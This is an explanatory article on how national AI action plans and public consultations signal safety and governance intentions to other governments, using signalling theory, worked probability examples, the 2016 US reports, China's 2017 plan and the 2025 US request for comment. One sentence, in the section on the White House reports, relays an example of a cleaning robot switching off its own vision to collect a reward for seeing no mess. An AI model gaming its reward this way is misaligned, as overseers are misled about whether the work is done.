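# How national AI action plans and public consultations signal safety and governance priorities to other countries

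## What national AI plans and public consultations are, and how other governments read them

A national AI action plan, or national AI strategy, is a government document that sets out what the state intends to do about artificial intelligence (AI). It is usually not law. A public consultation is an open invitation to comment on a policy before ministers settle it. The American form is the request for information (RFI), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in which an agency asks for views without proposing a rule. Governments produce plans and consultations mainly for domestic reasons, such as coordinating ministries, attracting investment or answering critics. Other governments, companies and analysts also read them, because outsiders cannot observe a government's intentions directly and a plan is often the fullest statement of them available.

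Canada and Finland had national AI strategies as early as 2017, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. By 2021 the OECD's public database held more than 620 national AI policies from over 60 countries. Poorer countries have since joined in, and emerging economies adopted more than half of the 2024 strategies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey. Its editors warn that their count measures "policy intent rather than actual progress", because it covers what governments have published and not how well they have carried it out.

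Foreign readers have to infer what fills that gap, and how well they do so matters a great deal for safety. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that countries and companies that cannot tell whether others are a threat will cut more corners on safety to avoid falling behind. They would have more room to be careful if they could tell.

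### What a plan contains, and what it lacks

Most plans cover the same few subjects. On safety, a government may promise tests of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), research on keeping such models under control, or an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Governance covers the powers of regulators and the choice between binding rules (legal duties with penalties) and guidance or voluntary codes. The research chapters cover grants, institutes and university places, and the industry chapters cover efforts to get firms and public services to use AI. Infrastructure includes data centres, chips, electricity and data. Many governments now pursue sovereign AI under this heading, meaning computing, data or models under their own control. Diplomacy covers the partners a country wants, the standards it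 favours, and the technology it will sell or withhold.

Readers can learn from how much attention a plan gives each topic, as well as from its specific promises. Galindo and colleagues compared the sectors that 21 countries had singled out and found health care on nearly every list but cybersecurity on only four. It also matters which ministry leads on a strategy, most often one responsible for communications and information technology, the economy or finance, or education and science. Readers expect an economics ministry to write about growth, so a long safety chapter from one would be more surprising and informative than the same chapter from a science ministry.

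A national AI plan lacks the force of a law or a budget. A law binds companies and citizens, courts enforce it, and the government needs a new vote to repeal it. A budget provides money, though only for a limited term. A plan may name a sum that no legislature has approved, or no sum at all. Galindo and colleagues found that governments did not always state their yearly spending on AI research, and that no comprehensive method existed for comparing that spending across countries.

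An executive order is harder to classify. US federal agencies must follow a president's order within the limits of existing law, but the next president can cancel it in a day. Owen Daniels used President Biden's order on responsible AI use as his example in *Costly signaling* (2023), an essay from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, on how governments can prevent miscalculation by making their intentions clear. In January 2025, the Trump administration issued its own order rescinding earlier AI directives. Biden's order did bind agencies while it lasted, whereas a government can drop any part of a plan without repealing anything until a legislature, a treasury or an agency acts on it.

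### A consultation, step by step

Galindo and colleagues list interviews, surveys, online forums, hearings, workshops and focus groups among the ways governments consult. They found that expert groups and workshops were the most common, though Canada and Chile, for example, also sought out ordinary citizens. A written consultation open to everyone gives outsiders the best record to follow, because it proceeds in steps and each step reveals something.

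Foreign governments reading a consultation can start with its questions. A ministry that asks how to define a high-risk AI system has all but decided that such systems need rules, while one that asks which rules are holding companies back is starting from a concern about the burden of existing rules. Readers can also draw conclusions from what is missing. If forty questions deal with skills, copyright and electricity and none with losing control of advanced models, a reader may infer that officials do not expect to act on that danger. That inference is shaky, because another ministry may be responsible for the subject or the cabinet may have already made up its mind. Looking at the government's other open consultations can help test it.

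Three weeks is enough time for a large company with a policy department to respond to a consultation, but hardly enough for a small charity or university group that must find someone to write the response. A very short deadline also suggests that the main lines of the policy already exist, or that ministers care more about the timetable than about the answers.

Most responses to public consultations come from organizations with a stake in the outcome and the staff to write a submission, so a tally of responses does not measure public opinion. Hearings in the US Congress give a rough idea of the imbalance. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI witnesses there in 2025, of whom 37% came from industry and 15% from academia. The comparison is inexact because committees choose their witnesses, while anyone may answer a consultation. Where the rules permit, foreign companies and even foreign governments also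 submit comments, using the consultation to lobby another country's government.

If a government publishes the responses to a consultation in full, a foreign analyst can see who asked for what. If it publishes only a summary, everyone depends on what officials chose to include. Each response shows what its sender wants, but a hurried reader abroad can easily mistake a developer's request for lighter rules for the government's own position.

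Officials sort the answers into themes out of public view and decide whether to weigh them by how many people gave them or by the strength of their arguments. A statement that most respondents agreed means little if one campaign sent in thousands of identical letters.

Other governments usually learn the most from the government's reply to a consultation. If ministers made a specific proposal, other governments can compare the draft with the final text to see what changed and whom the changes favour. If a mandatory duty disappears after industry objects, they learn how much pressure it took to end that commitment. The lack of a reply is also informative, though a change of minister explains some cases. A request for information (RFI) is less useful for this purpose because it contains no draft proposal to compare with the final text.

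Consulting also carries a small political risk for ministers. When they ask in public how a mandatory rule should work, they raise the hopes of its supporters and give them a text to quote if the rule is never made. Economists and political scientists have studied for half a century how much a reader should infer from a willingness to take such small risks.

### When words are believable

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. The applicant knows more but has good reason to exaggerate. Spence asked when education could show employers which applicants are productive, even if it taught nothing useful.

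In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't get that education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and more productive workers do if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive one with 1.25 instead of 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, which confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are better.

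So a signal is not informative just because it is burdensome to send. It has to be more burdensome for a sender who lacks the intention it signals than for one who has it. If the burden is the same, both send the signal or neither does, and the receiver learns nothing. A government that means to leave AI companies alone can write a safety chapter about as easily as one that means to supervise them. Setting up an institute with real access to unreleased models would be harder for a government whose ministers want fast releases, because they would have to deal with its findings.

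Spence took some of his vocabulary from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who had written about states. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* recounts that Jervis's 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, separated signals, which an actor can produce "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Political scientists now mostly speak of cheap talk and costly signals instead, and use "signal" for any statement or act from which others infer intentions they cannot observe. A minister's speech about AI safety would be a signal in Jervis's narrow sense, while the number of engineers the state employs to test models is closer to an index.

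Cheap talk, a statement that the sender can make or abandon without penalty, can still convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. A sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message, and the receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, unless their interests coincide, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

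An invented example shows why. Suppose a government knows how strict its AI rules will be on a scale from 0 to 100, while other governments think every value equally likely. They want to match their own rules to the true figure, but the government wants them to go 10 points higher so that its own companies have an advantage. If it announced exact figures, it would always add 10, so nobody would believe them. But other governments can believe a vaguer announcement of either "light", meaning 0 to 30, or "strict", meaning 30 to 100. They would respond with the midpoints, 15 and 65. A government whose true figure is 30 wants a response of 40, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Below 30 it does better by saying "light", and above 30 by saying "strict", so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted a response 25 or more points above the true figure, other governments could no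 longer believe even these two words.

The more the two sides' interests differ, the vaguer a message must be for the receiver to trust it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when the two sides share the same interests, but messages carry no information when their interests are directly opposed. Allies who want common testing standards can therefore learn more from each other's plans than rivals can.

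Even rivals may learn from each other's statements. The usual models of a crisis let a threatened state only stand firm or back down. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) also let it take other steps, such as arming itself or finding new allies, and showed that an adversary's words alone can then change how others judge its intentions. By analogy, an AI plan that announces a bid for dominance may drive other countries to build their own chips and models, so a government that publishes one anyway has shown that it accepts that risk.

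*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use when talk is not enough. They can tie their hands by committing themselves before a domestic audience that will punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending immediately on something like mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon noted as a puzzle that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

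One reason may be that real acts combine the two types of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, provide some direct evidence that politicians respond to such signals. In their survey experiment, both types affected how members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, judged another side's resolve. But resolve in a military crisis is quite different from sincerity about AI testing, and the effect may not be as large there.

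### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, expanded Fearon's two mechanisms to four by classifying costs according to whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. CSET's October 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* matched each of the four with examples from AI policy, according to its summary.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
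|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who backs down pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a series | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

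A published plan works mostly by tying the government's hands, a mechanism under which CSET includes unilateral policy statements. How strongly the plan binds the government depends on who would object if the government reversed it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubted that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Most safety promises in AI plans are made to the home public, which makes them more binding, but only where that public cares about the subject and remembers the promise.

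Sunk costs work differently. Once a government has built a test facility, the money is spent, but ministers can still ignore the test results. Readers abroad learn that the government thought testing was worth the money. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements for AI as sunk costs, reasoning that their costs are built in from the start.

Installment costs need more care because so many plans consist of them. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base sinks costs, and maintaining it means paying every year. Announcing that the United States will build it sinks no costs yet and only promises a future payment. Sometimes the sender can stop paying, and Quek notes that the promise may then need some hand-tying to support it. A statement in an action plan that the government will fund a safety institute for five years is this kind of signal. It becomes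 stronger when a legislature approves the money, and stronger again when the institute hires people.

The standard example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter. A state pays for it now and recovers part of the expense only if war comes, through lives saved and damage avoided. CSET's AI example is research that makes it easier for people to inspect how AI models work. That spending could plausibly pay for itself by making inspections cheaper, which is worth most to a government that later demands them.

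Quek also tested the mechanisms in experiments. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, however, raised credibility even when they were low. If the pattern holds for AI policy, other governments would find a token budget for a safety institute about as convincing as no budget.

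Even a costly signal can fail to show a government's real intentions. Patell and Guest deal with an extreme case, in which AI might let one state threaten the survival of others. An aggressive state would then willingly bear sunk or installment costs to look restrained until it was strong enough to act. Less is at stake in the ordinary case, but a government that wants foreign researchers or easier access to chips also has a motive to fund a showpiece. Patell and Guest also object that signalling models usually assume the sender's character stays fixed, whereas officials leave office and those who stay change their minds. This objection applies to every plan, since even a sincere and costly promise may not outlast the next election.

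### Messages for voters that foreigners overhear

In all these models, a sender tries to convince a particular receiver. AI plans rarely fit this description, because governments write them for voters, firms and other ministries. *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) draws on an earlier analysis of 34 national plans and treats the plans as signals to many receivers, including other countries. It sorts the signals by whether the government meant to send them and whether they were true.

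Traditional signals are deliberate and true, such as an account of projects already under way or of money allocated to research. Inadvertent disclosures are true but not aimed at anyone, such as a country's number of AI publications, which is on record whether or not the plan mentions it. Opportunistic signals are deliberate and false, such as a promise to give citizens a part in designing AI policy in a country where citizens are hardly ever involved. Mixed signals are false without clear intent. For example, a plan may declare that public bodies will use anonymised data when nothing in the country's practice supports this, and an outsider cannot tell whether the government meant to mislead or was confused.

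A government writing an AI plan for its own voters has little reason to deceive foreigners, which can make the plan more useful abroad. When it admits to its own industry that the electricity grid cannot supply new data centres, a rival learns something true about its capacity. But foreign readers can also be misled, because they often lack the political context that readers at home have. Defence planners elsewhere may read a promise to win the AI race as a strategy when it was included to please a domestic audience. Other governments may also take a chapter that stresses safety as a real priority when it was included to satisfy a coalition partner whom the prime minister intends to ignore.

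Readers also bring their own expectations. Jervis's work on perception, as Snyder summarises it, showed that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how much of the harm an opponent does is intended, and underestimate how much of its behaviour is a reaction to their own. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Signals can also cause problems with partners. According to CSET, when the US government signalled its commitment to "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, it risked a breach with partners who do not share those values, and charges of hypocrisy.

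Fatima and colleagues offer a modest test of whether a signal deserves trust. It does if the claim is logically linked to conditions in the country and different sources agree. In practice, that means reading the plan alongside the budget, the country's laws and the regulator's job vacancies.

### How far a document should move its reader

Spence described the employer's learning as revising a prior probability estimate into a posterior one after seeing new data. Bayes' rule determines how large the revision should be. A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how talk differs from a costly signal.

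Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that another government is cautious about AI. That government then publishes a plan with a chapter on safety. The ministry estimates that 90% of cautious governments would include one, as would 70% of the others, because a safety chapter is easy to write and sounds good. Out of 50 cautious governments and 50 others, 45 cautious governments and 35 others would include the chapter. Cautious governments make up 45 of those 80, so the ministry's estimate rises from 50% to 56%.

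Suppose instead that the government had built and funded a testing institute, which 80% of cautious governments and 20% of the others would do. Now 40 of the 50 governments with an institute are cautious, so the estimate rises to 80%. How far the estimate moves depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 90 to 70 for the chapter and 80 to 20 for the institute. The institute is therefore stronger evidence of caution, even though more cautious governments write chapters than build institutes.

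By the same figures, omitting the chapter can be more informative than including it, because nearly every government includes it. Only 5 cautious governments and 15 others would leave it out, so if it is missing, the estimated chance that a government is cautious falls from 50% to 25%, a far bigger change than the chapter's presence caused.

A ministry's prior beliefs strongly affect its conclusions. A suspicious ministry that starts at 10% ends at about 13% after the chapter and 31% after the institute, so two governments can read the same plan correctly and still disagree. Elections also change the estimate. If the ministry sees a 30% chance that a new government will take over, and knows nothing about that government's views, an estimate of 80% for today's ministers becomes 71% for whoever holds office later.

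In practice, the 90 and the 70 are hard to find. They are claims about how many governments of each kind would take a given action, so officials need many plans to estimate them, and some record of what followed. The European Commission (2026) has begun to monitor national AI strategies jointly with the OECD. The two also track investments, which makes it easier to compare what the strategies promise with where the money goes.

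### Four questions for every case

The plans and consultations that governments have issued since 2016 differ a good deal in form, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. What did the government say about safety? This includes what it left out, and whether the words stood in a chapter of their own or in a subordinate clause.
2. What backed the words? Money, staff, a statute or a deadline would count, and so would a political price for retreat.
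3. Who abroad responded? A response may be a minister's speech, a change of policy, a company's investment or an analyst's report. Silence is a possible answer.
4. What changed that has no better explanation?

Whether one country's plan influenced another's is the hardest question to answer. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one country to others through imitation, competition, pressure or learning, and Stanford HAI names it as one of the forces behind the growing number of AI strategies. But two governments may also set up similar institutes within months of each other because both were alarmed by the same new model or lobbied by the same companies. Influence is more likely if the later plan borrows wording from the earlier one, if an official cites the foreign plan as a reason, or if a government reverses its position when nothing at home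 would have led anyone to expect it. If the only evidence is that one document came out before the other, the influence is unproven.

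## The American AI reports of 2016 and China's plan of 2017

In October 2016 the White House published its first reports on AI. Nine months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some American analysts saw the plan as a response to the American reports, and the press soon complained that the US government had no response to it. This is the earliest case of two governments appearing to react to each other's AI plans that is documented well enough to check how much they did.

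### What the White House asked and concluded

The exercise began with *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published in the Federal Register on 27 June 2016. The request listed eleven topics, set a deadline of 22 July, and limited responses to 2,000 words. Safety and control came third, after legal questions and uses of AI for the public good, and OSTP held a public workshop on safety and control the day after the notice appeared. Foreign readers could tell that American officials considered safety a government concern, but not yet what they planned to do about it.

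On 6 September, White House technology officials Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses OSTP had received, which anyone abroad could download. The responses came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Respondents included Google's DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, which both raised the subject of autonomous weapons.

The main report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, found that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead, and the council largely agreed. The report's examples were self-driving cars and drones, which transport regulators already supervised.

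On safety, the council separated present problems from distant ones. It illustrated the present ones with an example from a recent research paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. The council wanted AI developers to learn from aviation and power stations how to test systems and show that they are safe. It accepted the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It said worries about machines more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the worries proved justified. It still recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and regular reports to senior officials on milestones in the field.

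Despite that passage, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI, which had answered the request, quoted the recommendation on long-term research. A reader with different hopes could have quoted the "little impact" sentence from the same page.

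The argument for public research money was that companies do too little basic research, because they bear the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council asked for a steady increase. A companion volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set out seven strategies, which covered safety, ethics and collaboration between people and AI. But as Federal News Network reported at the time, it set no agendas for agencies, which could pursue its objectives as their missions and budgets allowed.

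A third report, from the Executive Office of the President, covered jobs. White House economists expected automation to hit low-wage workers hardest, and the report called for "aggressive policy action" to help the people it disadvantaged.

American officials clearly expected foreigners to read these reports. On the main report's copyright page, they permitted anyone to translate the report and asked translators to send OSTP a copy. The council also recommended that the government monitor the state of AI in other countries. It named six countries, not including China, with which it had already discussed the subject: Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy.

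The reports' timing weakened them as a signal. They came out in the last months of an administration whose party lost the presidential election that November, so the officials who made the recommendations had almost no time to carry them out.

### What China promised

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets targets for three dates. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the whole text into English within two weeks, in *Full Translation*.

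| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and regulations, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
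| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

The promises in the last column are easy to miss in the original plan, where each comes at the end of a list about industry and technology. The fifth part of the plan gives more detail. The State Council promised research on who bears civil and criminal liability when AI causes harm, a system for tracing responsibility, and early work on safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. It also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and plans for emergencies.

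China's plan also called for supervising AI from the design of an algorithm to its use. Regulators would hold designers accountable and oversee how others applied their systems. The government would develop test methods and a shared test platform, certify products, and evaluate systems for risk, uncertainty and interpretability. Officials would monitor AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

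In the plan, the State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists.

The plan has targets for the size of the industry but no total budget. Money and staff came afterwards. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by the analysts Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich, describes an implementation office that the Ministry of Science and Technology led with 15 other agencies. Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, reported that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. He put total state spending in the tens of billions of dollars, though Beijing did not publish a figure. However, some of the apparent follow-through was relabelling. The ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition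 company iFlytek to a "national team" and gave each a field to lead, but according to Triolo and Goodrich none of the projects was new.

### How alike the documents are

Both governments expected companies to lead. The American council called the private sector "the main engine of progress on AI", and the State Council listed "market-dominant" among its basic principles. Both wanted the state to fund basic research, release public data for training and testing, and retrain workers whose jobs disappeared. They also chose self-driving vehicles as an early case for safety rules and wanted to track AI's progress to avoid being surprised.

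These resemblances are weaker evidence of borrowing than they look, because almost any adviser in 2016 would have drawn up a similar list. The unusual parts of the American reports are a better test, and most of them do not appear in the Chinese plan. The American council spent several paragraphs on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion". The State Council said nothing comparable, apart from a puzzling promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The American council also worried that biased software was influencing bail and sentencing decisions. The State Council wanted AI to help courts collect evidence and analyse cases, and did not mention bias.

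The American reports contain nothing comparable to the Chinese plan's output targets or its chapter on sharing AI between civilian and military institutions. They also lack the State Council's proposal to use AI to detect "group cognition and psychological changes" for the sake of social stability.

The Chinese plan was more ambitious on regulation. China promised new laws and gave dates for them, while the American reports proposed starting from existing rules and adapting them where necessary.

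### Did the American reports prompt the Chinese plan?

In the *New York Times* article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Metz (2018) called China's plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports. He quoted Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, who said the American documents were "seemingly the impetus for the formulation of China's national A.I. strategy". *Foreign Policy* had already made a similar claim in the headline *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), two months after China's plan came out.

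There is good evidence that Chinese officials were reading American reports on AI. Allen, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went to China four times in the second half of 2018. He found that Chinese government organisations routinely translated, circulated and analysed such reports, and that the officials he met knew recent American developments in detail. The State Council also gave foreign plans as a reason for its own. It wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies". It did not name the countries, but the United States must have been one of them.

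China had an AI policy before there was an American report to imitate. Triolo and Goodrich list the 2017 plan's predecessors. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme of May 2015, covered robotics and smart manufacturing, and a July 2015 plan for bringing the internet into industry included AI. A three-year AI action plan followed in May 2016, a month before OSTP published its request for information and five months before the council reported. That August, according to China Brief's *Technological Entanglement?*, a national science plan launched fifteen major programmes running to 2030, including ones on big data and intelligent robotics.

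Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, explained the plan mainly through this history. His analysis was one of three short ones published alongside the translation in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In his account, Chinese planners start from what they call the "dominant contradiction" of the period, which in 2017 was the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity. They derive lesser problems from it, level by level, and look for ways to solve each. Since Deng Xiaoping's time, they have expected science and technology to solve many of these problems. AI was the latest technology they turned to, after decades of campaigns to computerise government and industry.

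Triolo and Graham Webster also described a bureaucratic motive in the same publication. The Ministry of Science and Technology had been losing influence, and a national AI programme gave it renewed importance.

These explanations account well for the plan's form and its very long list of aims, but less well for why AI rose from a three-year industry programme to a State Council plan in 2017. The leading alternative to the American reports as an explanation for that rise is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. China Brief records that the match was described as a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Allen found the same impression in the armed forces. Some months later, a publication from a command centre of China's Central Military Commission argued that the match had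 shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command.

*China Brief* gives both AlphaGo and the American reports as causes of China's plan, and the two explanations don't really conflict. AlphaGo and the reports may also both result from rapid progress in AI. The American council wrote because AI was improving faster than experts had expected. On one popular test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. The American and Chinese governments could both see this progress, and each would probably have written something about it without the other's example.

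Kania's "seemingly" is therefore about the right hedge. The American reports probably helped persuade Chinese leaders that AI deserved a plan at the highest level, and may have sped it up. There is little evidence that they shaped its contents, and the claim that China would otherwise have had no large AI programme is hard to reconcile with the documents of 2015 and 2016. By the time the State Council published its plan, the officials behind the American reports had been out of office for six months, and any American push Beijing was reacting to had largely stopped.

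Evidence of American influence is clearer in a case from 2018, because a Chinese official cited an American action and drew a conclusion from it. The State Council had not done this with the 2016 reports. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components, which took it from profit to the edge of bankruptcy. That November, Tan Tieniu, a senior figure in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national legislators that the ban "fully demonstrates" why China needed core technologies under its own control. Allen, who quotes the speech, notes that self-reliance was already Chinese policy and that the ban made it urgent.

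### How Washington read the plan

According to Metz, American technologists saw China's plan as a direct challenge to their country's lead. He compared the plan to Apollo 11 and wrote that China wanted a $150 billion industry, which is roughly the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the core industry alone.

Creemers had already rejected the comparison in "Not a Moonshot", his contribution to Creemers and colleagues. He argued that Apollo had a single clear objective, whereas the Chinese plan was a wish list that said little about how to achieve any of it except by spending, and that some phrases were there only to placate rival agencies. He thought the plan was more than paperwork, because leaders had committed political capital to it, but he did not see it as a "ploy for world domination". He thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare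 for an ageing population.

The alarmed reading had a basis in the text, where the State Council wrote of seizing the strategic initiative in international competition and strengthening national defence. But wanting to reach "world-leading levels" is not the same as wanting to dominate, and the stronger word spread easily. Even the essay by Triolo and Goodrich, which was meant to correct exaggerations, includes a table that describes the plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".

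They complained mainly that readers had mistaken China's target for an achievement, citing "numerous unfounded reports" that it had already overtaken the United States. China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, against many dozens in America. Its one state-backed maker of graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI, was at least ten years behind. Companies had begun investing long before the government set its targets, so the state was joining a trend it had not started. Earlier national drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to have petered out.

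Allen, writing a year later, also found that American commentary was far from the facts, but some of his corrections went in the opposite direction. By mid-2018, Chinese officials believed they had already met their 2020 goal of joining the leading group, and Allen agreed. But they also knew their weaknesses. A Tsinghua University study he cites counted 977 top AI specialists in China and 5,518 in the United States. Allen confirmed some of Washington's concerns, finding that China's leaders considered AI critical to both military and economic power and were aggressively pursuing its military uses.

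American policy changed in these years, but it is hard to show that China's plan caused the change. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 warned of growing risks from AI and described China as a strategic competitor. When the translation of the plan appeared, Kania noted that Congress was already debating tighter screening of Chinese investment in AI start-ups, so the debate began before most Americans could have read the plan. Congress widened the screening powers in 2018.

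In the same year, NITRD (2018), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked for comments between 26 September and 26 October on how to update the White House's 2016 research plan. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order, Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (NITRD, 2019) followed in June, and the announcement of the plan described the order as an effort to "promote and protect" American AI.

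The updated research plan is some evidence that China's plan had no strong effect, although the order's title suggests a rival. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from a commission Congress set up to study AI and national security, found that the 2019 update largely kept the Obama plan and added one strategy, on partnerships between government and business. More of the text would probably have changed if the Chinese plan had changed how Washington thought about research.

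### The passages on law and safety

Triolo and Goodrich pointed out that the 2030 goal had drawn most media attention, although the translators' first assessment had also highlighted less prominent aims such as regulation. In that assessment, Triolo and Webster had called the plan's recognition that AI needed legal and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted". They expected Chinese rules to reflect Chinese ideology and urged the United States and the European Union to develop approaches that reflected their own values.

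Some foreign companies did take notice. The Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Matsushita helped draft a white paper on AI standards that a Chinese standards body published in January 2018. They had a commercial reason to take part, since standards can decide whose products a country buys.

The plan was harder for safety researchers abroad to interpret. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the plan's passage on supervision begins with national security and the protection of secrets. A promise to keep AI "secure and controllable" could therefore mean protecting the state as well as protecting against faulty machines. Kania pointed out that the plan included systems for monitoring threats to social stability, and that the police were already using facial recognition to track down dissidents as well as criminals.

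The State Council also promised to deepen cooperation on international rules for AI. Allen heard Chinese officials make similar appeals in 2018, when Fu Ying, a senior legislator, called for countries to cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". He was unsure how much weight to give such statements. That April, China had told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. Allen considered this the strongest sign of insincerity, though he added that states have often deplored an arms race while taking part in it.

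The domestic promises were easier to check because they had dates. China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, ahead of the State Council's 2025 deadline for its first AI laws and regulations.

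## The American request for public comment of 2025

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI action plan should include. It received more than 10,000 responses, compared with 161 when the Obama administration first asked the public about AI in 2016. The White House published the plan that July. Three teams analyzed the responses, so foreign readers can compare what Americans asked for with what the government adopted.

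### The order and the notice

The process began on 23 January with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave President Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Trump had revoked President Biden's main AI order three days earlier. Under the new order, the advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The administration had therefore decided to remove rules before anyone had commented.

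An entry in the OECD's policy database calls Trump's order a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risks. The entry is right about the direction, but it wrongly says the order revoked all actions taken under Biden's order. Trump's order only required a review of those actions, and some survived, including the government's institute for testing AI models.

The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) in the Federal Register on 6 February, on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials asked which actions would keep America dominant in AI and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper companies. They said Biden's AI order had imposed such requirements, so respondents knew which answers officials would welcome.

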